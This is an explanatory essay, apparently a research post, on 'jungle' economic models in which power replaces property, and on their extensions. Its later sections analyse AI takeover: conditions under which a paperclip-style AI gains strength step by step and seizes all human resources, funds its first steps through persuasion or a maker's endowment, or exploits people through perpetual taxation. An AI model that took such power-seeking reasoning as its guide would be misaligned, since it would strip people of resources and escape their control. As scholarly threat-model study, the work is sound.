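The stronger agent takes all of the first good because each unit adds 3 to its utility. The second good adds utility at a rate of 1/√(3 + x₂) per unit, which is never above 0.58, and the third good works the same way. The agent has room for two more units. Each of these goods adds less utility the more of it the agent has, so the agent does best by taking one unit of each. It holds (1, 1, 1) and leaves (0, 3/2, 1), which the weaker agent can consume in full. The stronger agent's utility is 11, and the weaker agent's is about 8.24.

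The same example shows how small thefts lead to the equilibrium. If the stronger agent held (1, 2, 0), it would be at its limit, but a small amount of the third good would be worth 0.58 per unit to it, compared with 0.45 for the second. It would therefore gain by taking some of the third good from the weaker agent and throwing away the same amount of the second. It would keep gaining from such swaps until it held one unit of each good.

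### Why satiation matters

The stronger agent chooses first, and its satiation point determines how much is left for anyone else. In this example, the weaker agent gets something only because the stronger one can't consume more than 3 units. If that limit were 4, the stronger agent would take (1, 3/2, 3/2), and the weaker agent's holdings would fall from 2.5 units to 1.5. If the limit were 5.5, the stronger agent would take everything.

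Richter and Rubinstein make the same point with a pie. Each agent wants a slice of a particular size, no larger or smaller. Agents take their ideal slices in order of strength until too little is left for the next one, who takes the remainder. The others get nothing. If five agents each want 30% of the pie, the strongest three get their 30%, the fourth gets 10% and the fifth gets nothing. If each wants 20%, they all get what they want, regardless of who is strongest.

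Piccione and Rubinstein knew that readers might object to the limits on consumption. They admitted that without limits the equilibrium would be uninteresting, since the strongest agent would get everything. But they thought assuming limits was no less realistic than assuming none, because people can physically consume only so much.

They agreed that people's desire for wealth has no obvious limit. But they thought people want great wealth for status, show or influence over how society shares things out, and that it makes little sense to model that desire in the same way as hunger. Standard market models also leave these motives out.

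Agents in the jungle want goods only to consume them, whereas the agents Omohundro and Bostrom described want resources mainly as a means to something else. An agent in the jungle can't become stronger by taking goods, because its place in the ranking never changes. The argument from physical limits is about people, and it doesn't obviously apply to a machine with an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible.

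The limits could also represent how much an agent can guard. Piccione and Rubinstein allow this reading but warn that it undermines their claim about efficiency, because an agent might have to leave goods that it would enjoy but can't protect.

### Strength in place of ownership

An exchange economy is economists' standard model of a market without production. It has the same goods and preferences as the jungle, but each agent has an endowment, the goods it owns at the start, instead of a strength. Nobody can take these goods without the owner's consent. The market is in equilibrium when prices are such that every agent buys the best bundle it can afford and total demand for each good equals the supply.

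Suppose that, in the example with three houses, agent 1 owns C, agent 2 owns B and agent 3 owns A. Agents 1 and 3 each own the other's favourite, so they swap. Agent 2 would prefer either of those houses, but neither owner will trade for B, so agent 2 keeps it. Prices that make A and C equally expensive and B cheaper produce this result. A jungle where agent 2 is the weakest produces it too, but there agent 2 ends up with B because it can't evict anyone, not because of the house it owned at the start.

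Piccione and Rubinstein use an example to show an even closer parallel between the jungle and the market. A chief has all the houses but wants only gold, and a group of merchants have different amounts of gold but want only houses. In the market, the richest merchant gets his favourite house, the next richest gets his favourite of those left, and so on. If the chief is weaker than every merchant, and richer merchants are stronger than poorer ones, each merchant gets the same house in the jungle as in the market.

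The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics states that market equilibria are efficient, and economists often cite it in favour of markets. Its counterpart in the jungle model is that jungle equilibria are efficient. The second fundamental theorem states that, under suitable assumptions, a market can produce any efficient allocation if the agents start with the right endowments.

This theorem also has a counterpart in the jungle, but only for houses. There are six ways to assign three houses to three agents, and three of those assignments are efficient with the preferences above. All three appear in the table, so someone who could choose the order of strength could bring about any of them.

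With divisible goods, the jungle can't produce every efficient allocation, because there are infinitely many of them but only a limited number of power rankings. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example with two agents, giving each agent half of everything is efficient and leaves both with a utility of about 9.62. A market would preserve that equal division if the agents started with it. The jungle can't produce it, because one agent always chooses first and gets a utility of 11, while the other gets 8.24.

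Efficiency is therefore a poor guide to whether an allocation is fair. The equal division and the unequal one are both efficient, because in each nobody can gain without someone else losing. Osborne and Rubinstein prefer to call such allocations "Pareto stable" because they want a name that doesn't sound like praise. Rubinstein (2012), in *The Jungle Tale and the Market Tale*, gives the example of someone with asthma who needs to live away from the sea. In the jungle he may lose the house he needs to someone stronger, and in the market to someone who happened to inherit it.

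When the goods in the jungle are houses, there are always market prices at which the strong are also rich, but there can be other prices at which they are poor. For example, if the strongest agent loves a house that everyone else likes least, the market may price it so low that the strongest agent is the poorest.

Piccione and Rubinstein designed their two-agent example to show that, with divisible goods, there may be no prices at which agents would be content to keep what they got in the jungle. The stronger agent has equal amounts of the second and third goods, and would be content with them only if their prices were the same. But the weaker agent has 3/2 of one and 1 of the other, and at equal prices it would want equal amounts too.

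They got round this by considering a series of price sets instead of a single one. In this example, the second and third goods become steadily cheaper compared with the first. As their prices approach zero, what each agent would choose to buy gets closer to what it already has, and the stronger agent, which holds all of the first good, becomes infinitely richer than the weaker one.

### The University of the Jungle

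Piccione and Rubinstein ended their paper with separate comments because they saw its purpose differently. Piccione wanted to show how much economic theory could explain about a world where people use power to take things. Rubinstein shared that interest but also called the paper a rhetorical exercise, meant to expose the message students absorb from their first economics course.

When Rubinstein presents the model in public, he asks the audience to imagine they are at an introductory lecture at the University of the Jungle. In the version he published in 2012, the lecturer promises to show how "an iron hand – not an invisible one" produces an efficient result with hardly any need for government. The lecturer defines an equilibrium, proves that it exists and is efficient, and briefly promises to remember the victims. Rubinstein sets this beside an ordinary lecture on markets that follows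 the same steps. He writes that his main aim was to criticise how universities teach economics, and that he doesn't like the jungle system either.

In his comments on the 2007 paper, he answers several defenses of the market against the comparison. He argues that just as markets encourage people to produce more, the jungle encourages them to become stronger, which is useful to a society that has to defend itself. He answers the objection that fighting wastes resources by arguing that a stronger agent can often get its way by threats alone, and that trade has costs too. Which system is better depends partly on how people acquired their initial wealth or strength.

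The reply about production is clever, but the jungle model doesn't support it. Agents in the jungle can't become stronger, just as agents in an exchange economy can't produce anything, so neither model shows what people would do if they could gain strength or produce goods. The comparison is most useful as a warning about the word "efficient". Proving that an arrangement is efficient isn't enough reason to approve of it if the same proof works for robbery.

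### What Piccione and Rubinstein left out

"Equilibrium in the Jungle" acknowledges that its idea of power is crude, and it gives much the same reason for each of its main omissions. The model was meant to match the exchange economy as closely as possible, so it leaves out whatever economists usually leave out of exchange economy models.

The jungle model takes each agent's strength as given, just as the market model takes people's initial endowments as given. Using strength costs nothing, just as trading and enforcing property rights cost nothing in the market model. Agents also can't band together against a stronger one, just as traders in the standard market model can't form groups to influence prices. Piccione and Rubinstein thought it would be easy to add these things but preferred to keep the comparison simple.

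This is a good reason if the purpose is to compare the jungle with a market, but it gives us no grounds to expect real conflicts to go as they do in the jungle, where the strong always win without losing anything.

Richter and Rubinstein point out that the model also simplifies by assuming that the stronger agent always wins a contest and that agents can always be ranked by strength. In reality, strength might depend on several qualities. Suppose the winner is whoever is better at two of these three: agility, speed and muscle. Agent 1 could then beat agent 2, and agent 2 could beat agent 3, while agent 3 beats agent 1. If all of them wanted the same house most, nobody could keep it for long, because someone else could always evict the occupant.

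An agent might also be strong in one place and weak in another. Equilibria still exist if each house has its own ranking of the agents' strength, but there may be several. For example, two agents might each occupy the house the other prefers, and each might be the strongest at the house it occupies. Both would gain by exchanging houses, and the result would also be an equilibrium, but neither can take the other's house by force, and the jungle has no trade.

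Piccione and Rubinstein extended the jungle model to goods that agents have to make, and under somewhat stricter assumptions it still has a unique and efficient equilibrium. But Piccione warned that this result might not hold if the strongest agent decided how to make things. That agent could have several ways to produce all it can consume, and might not choose the one that leaves the most for others. For example, it might burn the only firewood to bake its bread when coal would have worked just as well and a weaker agent needed the wood to build a shelter.

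The ban on coalitions matters most to the weak, because two agents who could each be robbed separately might be able to hold off the robber together. The lecturer at the University of the Jungle explains that the agents know this but can't organise because they can't sign binding agreements. Piccione planned to add coalitions in later work and reported that, based on preliminary results, the question of which coalitions would be stable was subtle.

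## What changes when the weak combine, resist or agree on rules?

The strongest agent in the basic jungle gets its first choice of everything because robbery uses up no resources, always succeeds and involves only two agents at a time. Economists have since relaxed each of these conditions. In their models, the strongest agent usually still does well, but it can lose its first choice, and the outcome is often inefficient.

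### Robbing several agents at once

*Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) lets an agent rob any number of weaker agents at once, so an agent that wants a pair of gloves can take one from each of two victims. The equilibria are then exactly the allocations that can result when agents choose in order of strength. This holds even if some agents have no use for more of a good, a case that Piccione and Rubinstein had ruled out.

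Robbing more people doesn't make the outcome efficient, though. Suppose there are two left shoes and one right shoe. The stronger agent wants only pairs, and the weaker one wants any shoe. The stronger agent takes a pair and doesn't care whether it also keeps the spare left shoe. If it keeps the shoe, the weaker agent goes without something the stronger one can't use. Only a gift would fix this, and the stronger agent has no reason in the model to make one.

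Sometimes a gift isn't enough, and the agents would have to trade. In another example, there is one unit each of two goods. The stronger agent can consume one unit in total and doesn't mind which good it is, while the weaker agent prefers a mixture. If the stronger agent takes all of the first good, the weaker one gets a utility of 1 from the second. Swapping half a unit for half a unit would raise this to about 1.41 without making the stronger agent worse off. This example is fragile because it depends on the stronger agent being completely indifferent between the goods.

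### Groups that pool their strength

Suppose a group's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. One agent has a strength of 10, and three others have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The strongest agent can rob any of the other three separately, but together they have a strength of 12 and can hold it off.

However, the three win only if all of them take part. The strong agent wins 15 to 7 if it bribes the agent of strength 5 to change sides. It still wins 10 to 7 if that agent merely stays out, and 10 to 9 if only the weakest of the three stays out.

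But the agent of strength 5 has a good reason to refuse the bribe. Once the other two have lost, it will face the strong agent alone, and the strong agent can take the bribe back. The group of three is safer for its members. If the agents of strengths 4 and 5 threw out the weakest, the agent of strength 5 could then rob the agent of strength 4, so the agent of strength 4 should not join in.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied a similar society, in which each person has some number of guns and can join others to fight the rest. They concluded that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two, and that the most powerful people may be left out of the ruling coalition. The agent of strength 10 is also left out here if the others think ahead.

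In *Coalition formation under power relations*, Piccione and Razin (2009) examined coalitions among agents that care only about their rank in society. In their model, a rule determines which of any two separate groups is stronger, and the agents divide into coalitions. Everyone in a stronger coalition ranks above everyone in a weaker one, and within a coalition the stronger individuals rank higher.

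Suppose seven agents, numbered from strongest to weakest, are so similar in strength that a larger group always beats a smaller one. Under any division of the agents, some group could improve the rank of all its members by forming a new coalition. In economists' terms, the core, the set of arrangements that no group can profitably upset, is empty.

Piccione and Razin therefore used a weaker test. An arrangement is stable if every group that could gain by breaking away would face retaliation from agents outside it, leaving some of the group worse off than at the start. The retaliation must itself pass the same test. Their example shows how this works:

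| What happens | Coalitions, strongest first | Ranking from top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Starting arrangement | 1, 3, 5, 7 / 2, 6 / 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 4 |
| Agents 3, 5 and 7 drop agent 1 | 3, 5, 7 / 2, 6 / 1 / 4 | 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 1, 4 |
| Agents 1, 2, 4 and 6 retaliate | 1, 2, 4, 6 / 3, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5, 7 |

Agents 3, 5 and 7 would each move up one place by dropping agent 1, but retaliation would then put them below where they started. If they foresee this, they don't change the arrangement.

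A group's strength is often harder to judge than an individual's, so Piccione and Razin also asked which arrangements would be stable for any plausible group strengths. Almost all of them follow the pattern in the example. The top coalition consists of every second agent in order of strength, starting with the strongest. The next consists of every second agent among those left, and so on, although the weakest agents may be placed slightly differently. Each coalition is then stronger than all those below it combined.

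These arrangements depend heavily on their leader. Without agent 1, the same pattern would put agents 2, 4 and 6 on top, followed by 3 and 7, and then 5 alone. Agent 3 would fall from second place to fourth, and agent 5 from third to last.

Piccione and Razin proved that ranking agents by individual strength, as in the basic jungle, is stable only if the strongest agent can beat all the others together. Otherwise the others can combine and move ahead of it. Being the second strongest may not help much either, since that agent ranks only fifth in the starting arrangement.

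### When wealth brings strength

In the models so far, robbery doesn't change anyone's strength. James Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) makes a group's power depend on its wealth as well as its members. A group can rob any less powerful group without losing anything, and the wealth it takes makes it more powerful.

*Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) states Jordan's rule precisely. One allocation dominates another if the agents who would gain from the change are together more powerful than those who would lose. The comparison uses the agents' holdings before the change and excludes those who would neither gain nor lose.

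In the simplest case, an agent's power is its wealth. If three agents have a third each, any two can rob the other and end up with half each, so an equal split is insecure. The only undominated allocations are those in which one agent owns everything or two own half each.

Jordan was more interested in stable sets. A set of allocations is stable if no allocation in it dominates another and every allocation outside it is dominated by one inside it. With three agents, the stable set also includes allocations that give one agent half and the others a quarter each.

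A division in which one agent has half the wealth and two others have a quarter each may look insecure, since the richest agent can rob either of the others if the third stands by. But the richest would then have three quarters and could rob the third as well. If the third agent foresees this, it helps the first victim. Together they have half the wealth, enough to match the richest agent, so the robbery fails. Each weak agent therefore has a selfish reason to defend the other, even without a binding agreement. Jordan proved that stable sets can be understood as such balances of power among agents that think ahead.

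Kerber and colleagues added each agent's own strength to its wealth. An agent can then securely own everything if its own strength plus the total wealth is at least the combined strength of the others. In the illustration with strengths of 10, 3, 4 and 5, the strong agent could keep all the wealth if owning it added at least 2 to its strength. The three weaker agents could hold it off before it had the wealth but could not take the wealth from it afterwards, so who holds the wealth at the start can matter as much as who is strong.

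Knowing everyone's strength may not be enough to predict the outcome. MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015), in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, constructed a case with one very strong agent and three weaker ones that can match it only if they divide the wealth among themselves in one of four particular ways. The case has two stable sets. Both include the allocation in which the strong agent owns everything, but each includes a different pair of the four divisions. The case is artificial, but it disproved a conjecture that such games have at most one stable set.

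Outcomes can also be inefficient if wealth brings power. Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* gives the example of redistributing land to people who would produce more with it. The extra output might be enough to compensate the original owners, but without the land they would lack the power to make anyone pay them. They therefore block the change, even though everyone could in principle benefit.

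### Fights that cost something and can fail

Economists who study conflict usually assume that agents have to divide their resources between producing things and taking or defending them. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reviews this work, which drops the assumption that someone enforces property rights perfectly and without using any resources. Economists usually model these conflicts with a contest function, which gives each side's chance of winning based on how much effort it makes.

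As an illustration, suppose two agents fight over goods worth 100. The stronger spends x on the fight and the weaker spends y, and neither gets its spending back. The stronger wins with probability

ax / (ax + y),

where a is its advantage. If a is 3, each unit it spends counts three times as much as a unit spent by its opponent. If each agent chooses the best response to the other's spending, both spend 100a/(1 + a)².

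| Advantage, a | Each spends | Stronger agent's chance of winning | Stronger agent expects | Weaker agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 75% | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% | 98.01 | 0.01 |

A fight between equals uses up half of what they are fighting over. With an advantage of 3, the stronger agent expects to gain only 56.25 of the 100 at stake, and the fight uses up 37.5. Both agents would prefer a peaceful division that gave the stronger one 75 and the weaker one 25. With an advantage of 99, the result is very close to the basic jungle.

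Fighting may also damage the goods. If it destroyed half of them, the prize would be worth 50, and the stronger agent with an advantage of 3 would expect about 28 from a fight instead of 56. It would then accept a much smaller share to avoid the fight.

Agents that have little worth taking are also safer when attacks use up resources and can fail. Suppose an attack uses up 5 units of the attacker's resources and succeeds 60% of the time, and the attacker loses nothing more if it fails. Attacking someone who holds 20 units brings an expected gain of 7, while attacking someone who holds 5 brings an expected loss of 2. In the basic jungle, an agent would take even the smallest useful thing from anyone weaker.

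*Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) finds that two agents may cooperate instead of fighting openly, even if they meet only once and one dominates the other. It also finds that, other things being equal, an agent with more valuable productive resources has less power, perhaps because someone whose work produces little gives up less by spending time on weapons. In Jordan's model, richer agents have more power because wealth adds directly to strength and nobody has to choose between working and arming. Whether the rich are powerful therefore depends on how easily they can turn wealth into force.

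Agents may also avoid fighting by bargaining over what a fight would bring. Schwarz (2019), in *From Jungle to Civilized Economy*, modelled agents that can challenge one another to costly duels with even odds. In his solution, each agent gets whatever the other doesn't claim, and they split the rest equally. If one claims all of 100 and the other claims 50, the first gets 75 and the second 25. Neither can get more by threatening a duel, because the other knows that carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off. This division isn't efficient, but it gives the agents secure holdings they can then trade. Schwarz concluded that a market could develop out of anarchy without a regulator or a social contract.

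### Robbery followed by trade

*Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, a Tinbergen Institute paper by Houba and Luttens (2025), asks what a stronger agent would take if it expected to trade afterwards. In their model, property rights protect some allocations, which limits what the stronger agent can take by force.

The paper's example has four units each of two goods. The stronger agent's utility is the product of the amounts it holds, and the weaker agent's utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts it holds. The stronger agent can use force alone to get any bundle in which four times the amount of the first good plus three times the amount of the second is no more than 16.

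Without trade, the stronger agent would take 2 units of the first good and 8/3 of the second, for a utility of about 5.33. The basic jungle model predicts this allocation, but both agents could still gain by trading. If the weaker agent can dictate the terms of the trade, it captures all of that gain, so the stronger agent can do no better than start with its favourite bundle.

If the stronger agent can dictate the terms of trade, it first takes 1 unit of the first good and all 4 of the second, although this bundle gives it a utility of only 4. This leaves the weaker agent with 3 units of the first good and none of the second, the worst position the stronger agent can force it into. The weaker agent will then give up 2.25 units of the first good for just 0.75 of the second. The stronger agent ends up with 3.25 units of each good and a utility of about 10.56, nearly twice what it could get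 by force alone.

The stronger agent took the second good as a kidnapper takes a hostage, because the weaker agent will give up a lot to get some of it back. So once the stronger agent has any bargaining power, we can't assume that it will take the bundle it likes best. Trade makes the final allocation efficient, but robbery still affects who gets what. A government can't rely on redistributing what people own at the start if the stronger agent can take some of it.

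### Claims that need a reason

Rubinstein and Yıldız (2021), in *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle*, added a rule to the jungle with one house for each agent. An agent can use its strength to claim a house only if it can justify the claim by a criterion that society accepts, such as education or wealth. Rubinstein and Yıldız call the set of accepted criteria the society's language.

The contenders for a house are its occupant and every agent who would rather live there than in their own house. A contender has a justified claim if at least one criterion ranks it above all the others. In a civilized equilibrium, every occupant has a justified claim to its house and is the strongest contender who does.

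The effect of requiring agents to justify their claims depends on how many reasons the language lets them give. If society accepts only one criterion, and it ranks everyone without ties, agents get houses in that order and strength makes no difference. If each agent can justify any claim by giving its own name as the reason, the rule has no effect and the strongest choose first, as before.

With two criteria there may be no equilibrium. In one of Rubinstein and Yıldız's examples, agent 3 is the strongest, followed by agent 1 and then agent 2. One criterion ranks the agents 1, 3, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1, so agent 3 is in the middle on both. Agent 1 ranks the houses A, B, C, agent 2 ranks them B, A, C, and agent 3 ranks them A, C, B.

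Suppose agent 1 lives in A, agent 2 in B and agent 3 in C. Only agent 3 wants to move. It is stronger than agent 1 and beats it on the second criterion, so it takes A. Agent 1 can then justify taking B from agent 2, which leaves agent 2 with C. Now agents 1 and 2 both want A. Agent 1 ranks highest on one criterion and agent 2 on the other, so agent 3 can't justify staying. Agent 1 takes A, agent 2 goes back to B, agent 3 gets C, and the cycle starts again. In every other arrangement, too, someone can justify moving or an occupant can't justify staying.

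Another example has exactly one equilibrium, and it is inefficient. Agents 1 and 2 each live in the house the other likes best, so both would gain by swapping. But agents 3 and 4 also want agent 2's house, and each outranks agent 1 on one of the two criteria. Agent 1 therefore couldn't justify living there, even though it is the strongest agent. Agent 2 can, because it ranks first on one criterion, so both stay where they are.

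Problems like these don't arise if every agent has some criterion in the language that ranks it above all weaker agents. The ordinary jungle equilibrium then remains an equilibrium under the rule, because everyone who envies an occupant in that equilibrium is weaker, so the occupant can always justify staying. If the condition fails and the criteria allow no ties, there is nearly always some set of preferences for which no equilibrium is efficient.

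Rubinstein and Yıldız explain what happens if agents obey the rule, but not why the strongest would obey it. They assume that agents use power only when they can justify it. In a real dispute over offices, a manager or a group of colleagues might enforce the rule, but the rule would then depend on their strength too.

### Which predictions survive

| Change to the basic jungle | Does the strongest agent still get its first choice? | Is the outcome still efficient? |
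|---|---|---|
| Robbing several agents at once | Yes | Not if it keeps goods it has no use for |
| Coalitions, with fixed strength | Its top rank is safe from every coalition only if it can beat all the others together | The model compares ranks, so one agent can rise only if another falls |
| Strength that grows with wealth | It can keep everything only if it can match all the others together | Not if owners block changes that would cost them power |
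| Costly, uncertain fights | Nearly, if its advantage is overwhelming | Not if agents fight |
| Trade after robbery | It may take something else and trade for what it wants | Yes |
| Claims that need a reason | Only if it can justify its claim | Not always, and there may be no equilibrium |

The prediction that the strongest agent takes what it wants is most reliable when that agent is stronger than all the others combined and can win without losing much. It is much less reliable when the agent is merely stronger than each of the others individually, which is all the basic jungle model requires. The claim that the outcome is efficient is more fragile, because it can fail even when the strongest agent faces no resistance.

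## When would an AI in the jungle take everything?

An AI in the jungle takes everything if it is stronger than every person and has a use for all they hold. If it starts out weak, it still ends up with everything as long as each person holds more than the AI must use up to gain the extra strength needed to rob them. Gans (2017) reached these results in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* by adding an AI to Piccione and Rubinstein's model. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2026.

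### An AI that is already the strongest

Gans ranks people by strength s, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and treats the ranking as a continuous line because there are so many people. There is only one kind of resource, and X is the total amount of it. A function f(s) describes how much people hold at each strength, and the area under its curve over a range of strengths is the amount held by everyone in that range. If X = 1 and f(s) = 1 at every strength, everyone has an equal share, and the weakest 30% of people hold 0.3 between them.

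The AI starts with nothing. Its payoff, such as the number of paperclips it makes, depends on its resources and technology, and extra resources never lower that payoff. As in Houba and colleagues' version of the jungle, a stronger agent can rob any number of weaker ones at once.

Proposition 1 requires that the AI's strength be above 1, so that it can rob anyone, and that it still gain from the last unit when it has almost all of X. Under these conditions, the AI holds everything in the only equilibrium.

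Gans omits the proof as trivial, but it takes only a few lines. Since even the last unit is useful, the AI is better off with everything than with any smaller amount. If anyone else held something, the AI could take it and be better off. Once the AI has everything, nobody is strong enough to take any of it back.

The AI would take everything even if it were only slightly stronger than the strongest person. A textbook chapter, *Welfare Properties of “Jungle” Exchange*, calls this kind of result "trivial and degenerate", but Gans treats it as the paperclip story. The AI is able to take everything because it is stronger than everyone else, and it wants to because even the last unit is useful to it. If it were satisfied with less, people would keep the rest.

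### Turning more of the world into paperclips

A paperclip factory today has no use for most of the world's resources, because it needs particular metals and machines. The AI therefore has a motive to take everything only if it has better technology, such as a way to make paperclips from more kinds of material.

In Gans's model, an AI that puts θ units of resources into research can use r(θ) units in total. The research takes θ of these, which leaves r(θ) − θ for paperclips. The AI keeps investing until one more unit of research would make only one more unit of resources usable, or until there are no more resources to make usable.

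In an invented example, X is 100 tonnes, of which the AI can use 20 at the start. If r(θ) = 20 + 8√θ, the AI spends 16 tonnes on research. It can then use 52 tonnes, so it turns the remaining 36 into paperclips and leaves the other 48 alone. If research is twice as productive, so that r(θ) = 20 + 16√θ, the AI spends 25 tonnes on research and can use all 100. It turns the remaining 75 into paperclips and leaves people nothing. The ability to do research therefore removes satiation only if each extra tonne spent on research makes more than one extra tonne usable, until everything is usable.

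### When strength costs something

So far the AI has been the strongest agent from the beginning. Gans thinks a newly activated paperclip AI would more plausibly have a strength of 0. It would have no special means of taking things from others or of stopping others from taking from it. It would have to use up resources to learn these skills, which could range from inventive ways of trading to violence.

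He writes c(s) for the cost of reaching strength s. The cost never falls as strength rises, and each further step costs at least as much as the one before. If the AI chooses a strength of y, it takes everything from everyone weaker. Let F(y) be what those people hold, which is the area under f between 0 and y. The AI's problem is to choose the y that gives the highest payoff from

F(y) − c(y).

Strength is a purely instrumental goal for the AI. It does not directly add to the AI's payoff, so the AI acquires it only for the resources it brings.

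Becoming slightly stronger brings in the holdings of the next person up, f(y), and costs c′(y), the rate at which the cost is rising at that point. Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the AI to go all the way to a strength of 1:

- **Every step pays.** At every strength, f(s) is greater than c′(s), so each person holds more than it costs to become strong enough to rob them.
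- **The last step pays, and the surplus never grows.** The surplus from each further step, f(s) − c′(s), never rises as the AI gets stronger, and it is still positive when the AI reaches the strongest person.

Gans presents these two conditions as alternatives, but the longer one implies the shorter one. If the surplus never grows on the way up and is positive at the top, it must have been positive all along. So the proposition needs only the shorter condition, that the surplus is positive at every step.

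Two examples with equal holdings, f(s) = 1, show how much depends on the cost of reaching strength s, which is s²/4 in the first example and s² in the second.

| AI's strength | Takes | Keeps if strength costs s²/4 | Keeps if strength costs s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

If reaching strength s uses up c(s) = s²/4, then c′(s) is s/2, which never exceeds 0.5, while the next person always adds 1. The AI therefore goes to full strength and takes everything people have. It uses up 0.25 on the way and keeps 0.75 for paperclips.

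With a cost of s², c′(s) is 2s, which reaches 1 when s is 1/2. Beyond that point, the AI would lose more by robbing the next person than it would gain. So it takes everything from the weaker half of people, leaves the stronger half alone, and ends up with 0.25.

Raising the cost further would protect more people, starting with the strongest. At 5s², the AI would still rob the weakest tenth, because the first small amounts of strength cost almost nothing. It would leave everyone alone only if even the first small amount cost more than it brought in, as it would at a cost of 2s.

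How much the AI takes also depends on how resources are distributed. Suppose strength costs s²/4 again, but holdings fall steadily from 2 for the weakest person to 0 for the strongest, with the same total of 1. The AI now stops at a strength of 0.8. It leaves the strongest fifth of people alone because they hold only 4% of the total, which is less than it would cost to overpower them.

### Paying for each step with the last

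An AI may be unable to carry out a plan even if the plan would yield more resources overall than it uses. Gans therefore adds the condition that, at every point, the AI must already have taken enough resources to reach the next level of strength.

Suppose the weaker half of people hold 0.1 of the total, the stronger half hold 0.9, and each half divides its share equally. Reaching strength s costs the AI s/2. At full strength, it would have taken 1 and spent 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. But at the halfway point it would have taken only 0.1 and would have needed to spend 0.25. An AI that started with nothing could never get that far, but one whose maker gave it 0.15 at the start could.

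When every step gains the AI more than it costs, this problem arises only at the start, because the AI's surplus grows as it gets stronger. An AI with nothing can't cover any cost, so Gans needs c(0) to be 0, which lets it rob the weakest person for free. He notes that philosophers usually describe the AI getting its first resources by persuading people or trading services with them. If there were a fixed cost of 0.05 before it could rob anyone, the AI in the s²/4 example would still end up with 0.70, but it would have to get the first 0.05 without robbing anyone.

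### People who resist, and people who keep working

In Gans's model, acquiring strength takes resources but using it does not. Once the AI is strong enough, every robbery is certain to succeed. Requiring resources to acquire strength already goes beyond the usual jungle model. *The Market and the Jungle* (2026), for example, still assumes that coercion takes no resources.

Strength in the jungle model is also a single number, so an AI that can beat someone at one thing can beat them at everything. It therefore takes everything from weaker agents and nothing from stronger ones. A real AI might be very good at breaking into bank accounts but unable to seize a mine, in which case it would take some things from nearly everyone.

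Every person in the model acts alone, so people can't form coalitions to hold off a stronger agent. They also don't improve their defences, so the stronger half do nothing while the AI works its way up through the weaker half. If the stronger half could raise the cost of strength from s²/4 to s², the AI would stop halfway and they would keep the 0.5 they hold. They would therefore gain by spending any combined total below 0.5 on this, provided they could agree on who contributes.

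The jungle model also assumes that the total amount of resources is fixed and that the AI takes its share once. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers people who go on producing. Its AI gives no weight to human welfare, wants zinc for its paperclips and is too strong for any government to punish. Each year it can steal all the zinc people have or take only part of it, as a tax. If it steals everything, people have little reason to produce as much again.

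Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year once people produce less, and T what it gets every year from the tax. Let δ be the value it places on next year's zinc compared with this year's. Thompson shows that it prefers the tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With invented values of 100 for S, 10 for s and 40 for T, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 2/3. So even an AI that could take everything and had a use for all of it might leave people a share. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough for this. He gets the same inequality when people can't resist but can move to the territory of a rival AI that steals less.

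His bleakest case is an AI that deals with people only once. Even then, people can refuse to produce more zinc than they need for themselves until the AI pays in advance, because it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist. But his game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI never gets a chance to take its payment back.

The argument for taxing depends most on s. If the AI could take over people's land and energy and produce zinc with its own machines, stealing might bring in as much in later years as the tax would, so the AI's patience would not protect people. Thompson replies that the AI would have better uses for its computing capacity and would leave the zinc to people. This reply holds only while people are worth more to the AI than the resources they use up.

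### What people held before the AI arrived

Proposition 2 also depends on people's starting holdings, f(s), which Gans takes as given. The following check, which is not in his paper, applies his definition of equilibrium to the people in his model before there is an AI.

In a jungle, people keep what they hold only if nobody stronger wants it. Houba and colleagues added starting holdings to the basic jungle and found that, under the standard assumptions, they affect only whom the strong take from, not what anyone ends up with. So if everyone in Gans's model could always use more, the strongest person would have taken everything before the AI arrived. Equal holdings would last only if an equal share were enough for everyone, which Gans doesn't establish. His model specifies how people turn resources into utility, but not a point at which they have enough.

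The table shows what difference this makes when strength costs s²/4 and the total is 1.

| How much each person can use | Holdings before the AI arrives | What the AI must spend before it reaches anyone worth robbing |
|---|---|---|
| One equal share | Everyone has one share | Almost nothing |
| Two equal shares | The stronger half have two shares each, the weaker half nothing | 0.0625 |
| No limit | The strongest person has everything | 0.25 |

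Proposition 1 holds in all three cases, since an AI that is already the strongest can take the total from whoever holds it. Proposition 2's condition holds only when an equal share is enough for everyone. In the other two cases the weakest people have nothing, so the AI would spend more on its first steps than it took. It would still have 0.75 left after its spending if it reached full strength, but it would need resources from somewhere else to begin. If reaching strength s requires s² in resources, the AI that stopped halfway with 0.25 would no longer take more than it spent at any level of strength.

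The AI's own holdings are also insecure. An AI that stops halfway with 0.25 is weaker than half the population, and anyone in that half could take the 0.25 if they had a use for it. They could also rob an AI that was still gaining resources, before it could turn them into strength. The AI might avoid this by hiding what it had or by growing faster than people could react, but the model includes neither possibility.

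More realistically, the strong leave the weak alone because laws and police protect what people own. That would make Gans's starting holdings stable even if everyone wanted more. But to rob the weakest person, the AI would then have to get past the same police who protect everyone else, so even its first step would now meet resistance.

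## Would an AI refuse to create a stronger AI?

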